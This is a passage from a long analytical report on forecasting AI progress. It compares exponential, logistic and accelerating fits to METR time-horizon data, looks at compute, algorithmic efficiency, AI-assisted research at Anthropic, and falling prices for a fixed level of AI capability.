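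If base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, as the model claims, it can at most double after that. *Think Fast* provides a separate check, because its series comes close to measuring base ability by giving models no room to reason. An exponential fitted that series best, with noisy estimates of the doubling time ranging from 246 days for mathematics and science to 387 days for language and reasoning. This is some evidence against an early plateau, but the comparison did not include a logistic curve, and training in reasoning may also improve a model's immediate answers.

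### One S-curve after another

Technologies that each level off can still produce a long exponential trend between them. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about this for k technologies whose contributions multiply, each a logistic curve with its midpoint a fixed interval α after the previous one:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Before the first midpoint, f grows like e^(kx). Between the first and last midpoints, it grows more and more slowly. After the last midpoint, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. On a logarithmic chart, each technology adds a slope of about 1 until its midpoint and almost nothing afterwards, so the total slope is roughly the number of technologies that have not yet passed their midpoints. With three technologies, the slope falls from about three to two, one and then zero.

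The theorem describes a trend that flattens in steps, whereas METR's series has become steeper since 2023. The two-ability model fits the steeper slope better because, in that model, reasoning contributes nothing until developers introduce it. The trend can stay exponential indefinitely if new technologies keep arriving. For example, if a new technology arrives every 28 months and each eventually multiplies the time horizon by 16 (four doublings), the long-run doubling time is seven months, even though each technology reaches a plateau.

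Ge and colleagues conclude that anyone who extends METR's trend line is relying on further breakthroughs as large as reasoning. They grant that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade. But by their account, METR's series contains only two such breakthroughs, far too few to estimate how often more will arrive. Curve-fitting cannot make up for having so few examples, and they leave the question to people who know the technology.

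### Evidence of a speed-up in 2024

Growth may instead have become faster than the long-run trend. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI believes a new, faster trend in its capability index began in early 2024. The shorter doubling times in recent windows of METR's data also suggest that growth has sped up.

Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves is a better test than those described so far because it scores predictions. For each measure, the researchers fitted every curve to the earliest results, predicted all the later ones, then added one more result to the fit and repeated. They chose in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the six months after the last fitted result. They also prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and reached the same broad conclusions each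 time.

Two independent straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best predicted three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. For METR's series, the lines are straight in the logarithm of the time horizon. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI does not claim that reasoning alone caused this, because developers also began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) within the same few months.

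The fourth measure, an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics problems, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The speed-up may therefore be specific to such problems. The WeirdML result is uncertain, however, because it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

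None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off at a ceiling. Two of them, the pair of lines and the line with one kink, could have shown slower growth in their second part but did not. Epoch AI did not test a logistic curve, and Ge and colleagues did not score predictions, so neither study compares all three hypotheses on data not used to fit the curves.

The flat stretch that Fithian and Nguyen found between 2 and 30 minutes is unlikely to explain the speed-up. It could have produced a false kink, because systems passed through that range in 2023 and 2024, but METR's values closely match their ability scores, which involve no conversion into minutes.

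Joel Becker, who co-wrote the original METR paper, raises other doubts in *Straight lines on graphs*, written as joelbkr. He suspects that the tasks which now provide most of the information increasingly resemble the ones AI companies train on, since both must be easy to check automatically. Progress on a more representative set of tasks would then be slower. Some harder tasks may also favour AI because an agent can call the scoring program repeatedly while it works. Becker adds that luck may have played a part, because with about 20 effective data points a change of trend is hard to tell from noise.

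### Choosing the window after seeing the data

In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found that the time horizon doubled about every six months. When they kept only the models from 2024, it doubled about every three months. They decided that no forecast based on such a short period would be reliable, so they wrote 66 very short tasks that let them measure models back to GPT-2. The doubling time over the longer series was 207 days, compared with 172 days for 2023–2025 on the original tasks. The difference is within the margin of error.

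How much can chance do? Suppose the true doubling time is always 196 days and each measured system deviates from the trend by about half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. That is roughly the scatter that remains in METR's series at an R² of 0.98, the figure Ge and colleagues quote. With evenly spaced releases, the fitted doubling time would fall in these ranges about 95% of the time:

| Window | Systems | Range of fitted doubling times |
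|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 12 | 181–214 days |
| 18 months | 10 | 145–304 days |
| 1 year | 7 | 122–501 days |

Measured over a one-year window, the same steady trend can thus appear to have a doubling time of four months or of sixteen. Someone who tries several starting dates and reports the most striking result will find extreme values more often than shown in the table.

Even so, the 89-day doubling time that METR measured from 2024 onwards is well outside the range for a window of that length, so independent noise of this size is a poor explanation for the speed-up. Errors that affect all recent systems together are a better explanation, and could come from wrong time estimates for long tasks or from tasks that resemble training problems. Measuring more systems on the same tasks would not remove these errors.

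A forecaster can guard against bias in choosing the window by justifying the starting date on grounds other than the slope. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses METR's 131-day doubling time, which covers the period since 2023, because researchers began to apply frontier AI to their own work in that period. That reason fits the paper's question, though its author could see both slopes when choosing. Fixing the starting date before the results come in is even safer.

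### Does each doubling get easier?

Researchers at the AI Futures Project expect doubling times to keep shrinking, by perhaps 10% with each doubling. They argue that AI systems fail at long tasks because they lack particular skills, such as planning or noticing their own mistakes. Moving from one-day to ten-day tasks probably requires fewer new skills than moving from six-minute to one-hour tasks. If AI systems acquire skills at a constant rate, later doublings will therefore take less time.

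Their second argument, which Kwa and colleagues also make, is that an artificial general intelligence able to do everything human experts can, at the required success rate, would have an infinite time horizon. A steady exponential never becomes infinite, so if anyone builds such a system, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. This follows from the definition and gives forecasters no date. It also gives them no reason to expect general intelligence sooner, because it only adds a requirement for reaching it.

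The definition of time horizon also causes problems for very long tasks. METR counts only successful human attempts, and most people who try a ten-year task never finish it. A system that succeeded at half of such tasks might already match the best experts, even though its time horizon would be finite.

METR's data can test part of the argument about skills. If later doublings are easier, the curve that Fithian and Nguyen drew of difficulty against human time should flatten as tasks get longer. They found it close to a straight line from 30 minutes to about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks, so each doubling in that range added about the same difficulty. The curve may still flatten for tasks that take weeks, for which nobody has data. A reader replying to Todd doubts that it will, because a junior developer who can handle projects of several weeks is not automatically able to lead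 one that takes years.

Forecasts that assume each doubling takes less time than the last are also very sensitive to how fast the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes seven months, the curve becomes infinite after 70 months with 10% shrinkage per doubling, but after 35 months with 20%. Existing data are not enough to distinguish these two rates from each other, or either from a one-time change in the exponential growth rate in 2024.

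The first results of 2026 are also ambiguous. According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success, well within its confidence interval, and on the trend or slightly below it at 80%. He expected Claude Mythos Preview to reach about six hours at 80%, which he equated with six months of progress in two months, and he said this result was one to watch. Naam reads the result as four hours, which is less than Todd expected but four times the one hour he gives for Opus 4.6. At 131 days per doubling, a fourfold increase would take almost nine months.

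Todd did not want to conclude much from a single system, because Mythos Preview may have been a fluke or the product of an unusually large training run, which would bring later progress forward. The model appeared to be far ahead of trend on Anthropic's version of the capability index and about on trend on Epoch AI's. The same reader explained that both results come from the same Anthropic data, and that only Epoch AI's version compares the model with OpenAI's and Google's.

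### Observations that would separate the curves

A logistic curve equals the exponential it initially follows, multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached. The table shows how far the logistic curve has fallen below the exponential at various times, for an exponential that doubles every seven months.

| Time | Share of ceiling reached | Exponential divided by logistic |
|---|---|---|
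| 21 months before the midpoint | 11% | 1.1 |
| 14 months before | 20% | 1.25 |
| 7 months before | 33% | 1.5 |
| Midpoint | 50% | 2 |
| 7 months after | 67% | 3 |
| 14 months after | 80% | 5 |

The time horizon of a single recent system is uncertain by a factor of two or more, so even at the midpoint of a logistic curve, one system could not show whether growth is logistic or exponential. Before the midpoint, the data determine the growth rate and starting level but barely constrain the ceiling, because doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later changes the early curve very little. A logistic forecast is therefore testable only if it specifies a ceiling. It is wrong if several new systems from different companies measure well above that ceiling. It would count against a steady exponential if record-setting systems fell further and further below the trend line over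 a year or more.

Faster-than-exponential growth is similarly ambiguous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a case in which AI systems help build their successors and each generation takes less time than the last. Growth is faster than exponential until the time per generation reaches a minimum, and then becomes exponential again at a higher rate. A hyperbola could predict well throughout the faster-than-exponential phase and then fail badly once that phase ends.

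Forecasters need doubling times from separate periods to tell a single kink in 2024 from a continuing bend. After a single kink, the doubling time would stay constant, say at 131 days. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, the doubling time would fall to about 77 days after 18 months. The time horizon itself would then be less than twice what steady growth gives, which is again within the uncertainty for one system. After 28 months, it would be eleven times what steady growth gives.

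By that time, though, both curves lie far beyond METR's longest tasks. A time horizon that starts at 12 hours and doubles every 131 days passes 200 hours within 18 months. Measuring such values would require tasks that take people weeks, and people would have to attempt them to provide a baseline. Forecasters can postpone the problem by tracking the 80% time horizon, which stays within the range of existing tasks for about ten months longer.

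## What drives the trends and what could slow them

Rival growth curves fit the data so similarly that forecasters can rarely tell early enough which one is right, so they also study what produces the growth. AI developers buy computing power (compute), hire researchers and look for more efficient ways to train models. These inputs have been compounding too. If they can keep compounding, capability probably will as well. If one of them stalls, how much progress slows depends on how much that input contributed to the trend.

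### Exponential inputs, straight-line scores

More compute reliably improves a language model, but with steeply diminishing returns. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Developers have still made large jumps in compute. GPT-3 used roughly 70 times as much as GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly 70 times as much as GPT-3.

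Many test scores follow a logarithm, at least in the middle of their range:

score = a + b × log(compute)

If developers multiply compute by g every year, its logarithm rises by log g and the score rises by a constant b × log g each year. This is why some writers call AI progress linear, referring to the scores, even though the inputs grow exponentially.

The table shows the same progress in different units. It assumes that effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grows 12-fold a year, as Epoch AI's estimates implied in early 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that the time horizon grows as training compute to the power 0.454, and the table's time horizons are based on that estimate. The index column applies the rule of five points per doubling.

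| Year | Effective compute | Loss | Time horizon | Gain in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 hour | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 88% | 3.1 hours | 8 |
| 2 | 144 | 78% | 9.5 hours | 16 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 69% | 30 hours | 24 |

Epoch AI's actual index has risen faster than this since late 2024, at 14 points a year.

Because returns to compute are logarithmic, each doubling of the time horizon takes longer than the last if compute grows linearly. With the exponent of 0.454, each doubling takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. If a developer starts with one unit of compute, adds one unit every year and finds no better algorithms, the first doubling takes 3.6 years and the second takes almost 17 more.

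### How fast compute and efficiency grow

Epoch AI got its 12-fold figure by multiplying two estimates. Training compute for the leading models had grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed a little under half of the total.

The estimate for algorithms is much less certain than the one for compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude. After three years of 3.5-fold annual gains, a given result would need 2.3% of the compute it needs today. With 35-fold annual gains, it would need about 0.002%.

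Estimates disagree partly because researchers hold different things fixed. Some measure the compute needed to reach a given loss on ordinary text, and others measure the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score. Developers can train specifically for a benchmark, or train a small model on a stronger model's answers. Both reduce the compute needed to reproduce an old score without advancing the frontier equally fast. Estimates also differ in whether they count better data and training after the initial run. Some improvements save far more compute on large models than on small ones, so the measured rate depends on the size of the models compared.

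This uncertainty affects how much of the trend would continue if compute stopped growing. If algorithms improve threefold a year while compute grows fourfold, they account for 44% of the growth in effective compute. If they improve thirtyfold, they account for 71%. But these shares would be a poor guide if researchers need ever more compute to find better algorithms.

### Why time horizons might grow in proportion to compute

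Whitfill and colleagues build their forecast on that dependence. They assume that a model's time horizon Y depends only on its effective training compute, which is training compute C times an efficiency multiplier A:

Y = F(A × C)

They then assume that the efficiency multiplier improves according to a standard economic model of research, with experimental compute E as the only input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

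Experimental compute is the computing power researchers use to try out ideas. The exponent λ sets how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this rate settles where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If compute growth then rises, researchers find ideas faster but run out of easy ones sooner, and if it falls, efficiency growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that at current growth rates, half of the adjustment takes only months.

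The last step combines the two equations. If training and experimental compute are both a constant share of total research compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant too. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, and halving one halves the other.

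The paper puts γ at 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With compute growing fourfold a year, these values imply that efficiency improves 3.7-fold a year and that the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months.

Whitfill and colleagues also tested whether γ is constant, using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so any difference in their time horizons should come from compute. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The relationship held over about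 four orders of magnitude of compute but levelled off slightly at the top. They call this consistent with their theory but not decisive. If the levelling off is real, future growth in compute will lengthen time horizons less than past growth did.

### How long a compute slowdown delays each milestone

To turn the theory into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending through 2030, as reported in the press. They assumed that spending keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that computing power per dollar improves as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

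An AI system that completes one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as simple extrapolation predicts. For 80% success on the same tasks, the delay would be seven years.

The delay is longer for the 80% time horizon because more of its doublings fall after the slowdown. If the time horizon doubles every seven months until 2028 and growth then drops to a third of its old rate, each further doubling takes 21 months, 14 more than before. The 80% time horizon is about a fifth as long as the 50% one, so it has to double about 2.3 more times to reach the same milestone, all at the slow rate. That adds 2.7 years of delay, roughly the difference between the paper's two results.

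These dates are based on the seven-month trend, which recent systems have exceeded. At METR's newer doubling time of 131 days, the same cut would add about nine months per doubling rather than 14. The faster trend is also a problem for the theory, because strict proportionality requires compute growth to have sped up by the same factor, about 1.6.

The theory also treats research labour, whether human or AI, as unimportant. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as a second input, assuming that staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, as they have at OpenAI. They find that halving compute growth would still cut time-horizon growth by about 45%. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, effective labour could grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a runaway process driven by software alone, and that it stops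 being accurate if one begins.

### Money, power and chips

If chips deliver 40% more computing per dollar each year, spending has to grow 2.9-fold a year for compute to keep growing fourfold. A company that spends $40 billion on compute this year would have to spend over $900 billion three years from now.

Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing indicates how close one developer is to such amounts. The company agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The SpaceXAI contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it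 to need more.

Anthropic's revenue has so far grown fast enough to make this plausible. It rose 1,300% to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). In the third quarter it reached $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, which thezvi considers disappointing. Four quarters of such growth would still multiply revenue by 4.4. But at the third-quarter rate, payments on the SpaceXAI contracts alone would use more than half of Anthropic's revenue, so the company depends on continued growth or on investors. KJZZ reports that investors are wavering between enthusiasm and worry about the scale of AI spending, and OpenAI has ruled out going public this year.

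Anthropic also booked a loss of nearly $81 billion in the first half, but this is a poor measure of whether it is running out of money. Most of the loss reflects the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares, according to thezvi, and the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

Electricity and chip supply set physical limits on the growth of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, power demand grows 2.9-fold a year. At that rate, the successor to a one-gigawatt data centre would need 23 gigawatts after three years, about the output of 23 large nuclear reactors. Power plants and chip factories take years to build, so some of these limits are foreseeable. A rising price of compute is another warning sign. In spring 2026, Todd thought the price might be trending upwards, which he would expect if algorithms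 were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips.

Developers can also run out of ways to use compute that bring quick gains. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the faster trend since 2024, considers whether the speed-up came from scaling reinforcement learning. Developers started with little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it very quickly, but the post estimates that they probably can't keep doing so for much more than another year. Growth would also soon return to its earlier rate if the gains came from giving models more compute for each answer. Even so, two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave time horizons about ten times longer than doubling every seven months would have.

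*Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, describes how Anthropic found another way to use more compute in 2026, by working out how to train a much larger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to good effect. A forecaster could therefore have been right that reinforcement learning would stop producing gains and still have been wrong to expect a slowdown.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI systems now write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors, so AI is itself an input to AI development. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed attempt by an outside group to measure the effect. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, data on algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. It also conducted about 15 interviews, according to the excerpts that thezvi quotes. Anthropic withheld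 a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It based this judgement on other evidence as well as the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's index scores.

METR's figure of 1.9 depends partly on three models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Based on public models alone, thezvi notes, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. The unreleased models are the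 strongest evidence against that view, but outsiders cannot test them.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI help, though with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose to 1.9 times the old rate, AI help would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

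Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for the 80% figure from METR's report of about 100 pages. The published evidence includes statements by staff, who in informal Slack polls rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. In work on its own survey, METR (2026) explains that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

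Even if a twelvefold gain on some tasks is accurate, the overall effect could be much smaller. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, all the work together takes 54% as long, which is a speed-up of 1.85 times. Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, tried to infer the overall effect from output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. He notes that others at METR disagree. Doubling researchers' output also may not double the pace of progress, because experiments still need compute.

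The timing only partly supports AI as the cause. Rodriguez, who summarised the study for 80,000 Hours, points out that the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But according to the model's documentation, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains that led to Mythos and attributed those it could identify to human research without significant AI help. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that in early 2026 AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic only about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. This is consistent with METR's account, in which other causes played a large part in late 2025 and AI's contribution grew later.

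### Replies to the study

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

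The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. In August, the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez writes that METR obtained a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, and the company acknowledges in a later version of its listing documents that it has crossed the threshold. Cotra, a colleague of the study's authors who followed their work, had already reached the same conclusion from METR's report and the wording of the policy.

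The philosopher Toby Ord reads the index scores differently. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump, and that growth is about 1.4 times the old rate after allowing for that jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores are only the part of METR's case that Anthropic left unredacted, and METR has indicated that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. Readers can't assess that reply without the evidence. But thezvi notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration before they started, so they were not trying to confirm their own forecast.

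Comparing Claude with other companies' models also gives a smaller speed-up. METR accepts that Anthropic may have been catching up, as Naam believes, but suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may instead have been less closely tuned to the tests. Thezvi prefers to compare Claude models with each other, because a new Claude should share its predecessors' weaknesses on the index. His comparison is more useful for forecasting Anthropic's next model, but not for forecasting the best system from any company.

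### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI help can speed up research without setting off a runaway process. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour, a one-time increase in researchers' productivity makes efficiency grow faster at first, but the easy ideas then run out sooner and growth falls back. Only continued growth in effective labour keeps progress faster. With the appendix's values and compute growing fourfold a year, effective labour would have to grow about 45-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to permanently double the growth rate of time horizons. Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Even if these self-reports are taken literally, doubling every three months would be 16-fold growth a year, less than the 45-fold required.

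*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, examines when progress would keep accelerating without growth in compute or human staff. He separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research work AI does per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for the acceleration to continue.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit research capacity. In Tadepalli's calibration, automating half of all tasks raises research capacity at most sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour, and automating 90% raises it at most 366-fold. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute must be spread over more tasks. When the available compute can do only as much work as the human staff, research capacity can at most double, however many tasks AI can do.

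Tadepalli calculates a return for capability and another for efficiency, each being the number of times that quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if both returns exceed 1. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations. That share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The tenfold disagreement about algorithmic efficiency is therefore the largest obstacle to determining whether progress will keep accelerating.

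The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out training runs and experiments as possible bottlenecks. Whitfill and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that only experimental compute matters. If they are right about experiments, 49% is too high. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) use a framework similar to Tadepalli's and also distinguish capability from efficiency. Tadepalli describes them as focusing on how to measure the strength of the feedback directly instead of deriving it from a model of tasks.

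In an essay for the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his break-even point is the same as Tadepalli's, his estimate implies a return of 0.1 to 0.2, which is below the low end of Tadepalli's interval for efficiency. Naam still expects very fast progress, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

He supports his view with OpenAI's records of real research work. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time, and their 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026. The index-based rule of thumb gives GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of that period, a horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long. In Anthropic's data, Claude likewise collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none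 autonomously. This is good evidence that AI could not yet run a research programme alone, but weaker evidence against METR's finding, because METR was told that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people.

### Extrapolating the acceleration

The most dramatic forecasts assume that the speed-up compounds. Rodriguez describes two years of progress taking one year, then six months, three months and six weeks. These times add up to less than two years however many steps follow, so this is another curve that becomes infinite at a finite date.

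The sequence requires the pace to double again after every two years' worth of progress. The table compares it with a pace that stays at twice the old rate and with one that rises by 20% after every two years' worth of progress. The entries measure progress in years at the old rate.

| Months from the start | Pace stays at 2× | Pace rises 20% per step | Pace doubles per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
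| 18 | 3 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 21 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 24 | 4 | 4.5 | no limit |

METR's result fits the first row, which is the same in all three cases. One measured speed-up shows that AI may be contributing to its own development, but only a later measurement could show whether that contribution is growing fast enough to compound. It would also have to separate AI's contribution from the effects of larger training runs and new human ideas. The doubling sequence also requires each generation of models to take half as long as the last, but faster coding does not remove the time needed for training, testing and building data centres.

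METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data, and found no evidence that any would stop further progress within 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Forecasters without METR's access can still state what has to continue for a trend to hold, such as fourfold growth in compute or revenue that covers the contracts, and check each condition as new figures come out. Predicting when a trend will break is harder, because developers may replace one exhausted input with another, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and because companies don't publish the most informative data.

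## Prices and costs: what falls and what rises

AI developers spend more every year, while the price of any given level of AI performance keeps dropping. Both can happen at once because "the cost of AI" can mean four different things:

- The price per token is what a provider charges for each token, a unit of text usually a few letters or a short word long, that a model reads or writes.
- The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of performance from any model on the market.
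- The price per task is what a buyer pays to have one task completed, counting all tokens and failed attempts.
- The frontier cost is what it takes to train the best system of the day, or to run it.

The clearest evidence shows that the price of a fixed level of capability has fallen fast while the frontier cost has risen fast. An individual model's price per token barely changes, and the data are too poor to show which way the price per task is moving.

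### Price per token

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected about 21,000 per-token prices that providers had published on current and archived web pages. Between January 2025 and July 2026, individual models' prices fell by only 7% a year, while the average price of the models on sale rose at about the same rate. Buyers still got more for their money because new models launched at roughly the same prices as the weaker models they surpassed.

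To measure that gain, Zhu used a hedonic regression, the method by which statisticians adjust computer prices for quality:

log p = α + β × θ + δₜ

Here p is a model's posted price, θ is its capability estimated from 64 benchmarks, and β is how much price rises with capability. The term δₜ varies by month, and its changes give the price change at equal capability. By this measure, prices fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

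The result is sensitive to the capability scale. In the variant that takes the capability scores at face value, excluding six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data reduced the estimated yearly fall from 59% to 32%, even though the models' ranking barely changed. The regression depends on the distances between models' scores, so Lewis's objection that a step in a capability score has no fixed size matters in practice.

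The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered Zhu's data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. A yearly rate fitted to these months averages a few sudden drops, and Zhu warns against using it as a forecast.

### Fixed-capability price

In November 2022, a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens. By October 2024 the price was $0.07, according to Stanford figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. The price fell more than 280-fold in 23 months, or about 19-fold a year.

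Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI extended this kind of comparison to several benchmarks, using prices per token from April 2023 to March 2025. They found that prices fell by a median of about 50-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which also makes its own estimates, rounds Epoch's range to about 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

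The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs to reach a given score. In September 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that includes token use. For each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. The cost of reaching a given score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

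Prices can fall much faster in individual cases. In one example that Pplware relays, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025 scored 75% (after a correction for guessing) on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. That is a 725-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, so extrapolating from these two models would greatly overestimate how fast prices fall on average.

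The price of a capability falls fastest when the capability is new. Emberson and Roodman found that, on average across the five benchmarks, the price of reaching a given score fell 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it and 32% a quarter two years later. Those rates are equivalent to 75-fold and 4.7-fold declines a year. If the slowdown between them is gradual, the price falls about 350-fold over the two years. A forecaster who extended the initial rate would predict a 5,600-fold fall.

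Gundlach and colleagues worked from the cost of running whole benchmarks. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025, and regressed the logarithm of that cost on the date and the log-odds of the score. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. For a fixed score, they found these yearly falls:

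| Benchmark | Yearly fall | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The programming estimate is compatible with no fall. This uncertainty matters for forecasting because companies use agents most heavily for programming. In the full sample, which includes models that were never the best value, the falls were 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold.

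The economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey get a similar rate using a different method, which combines data on electricity, chips, rental prices and algorithms. They estimate that the cost of a given level of performance falls 94% a year, or about 17-fold, according to Diario Financiero's *La IA crece más de 2.000% anual en EEUU*.

| Estimate | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Tokens at equal performance | about 50-fold (median) |
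| Korinek and McKelvey | A given level of performance | about 17-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | A benchmark question at an equal score | 13-fold |
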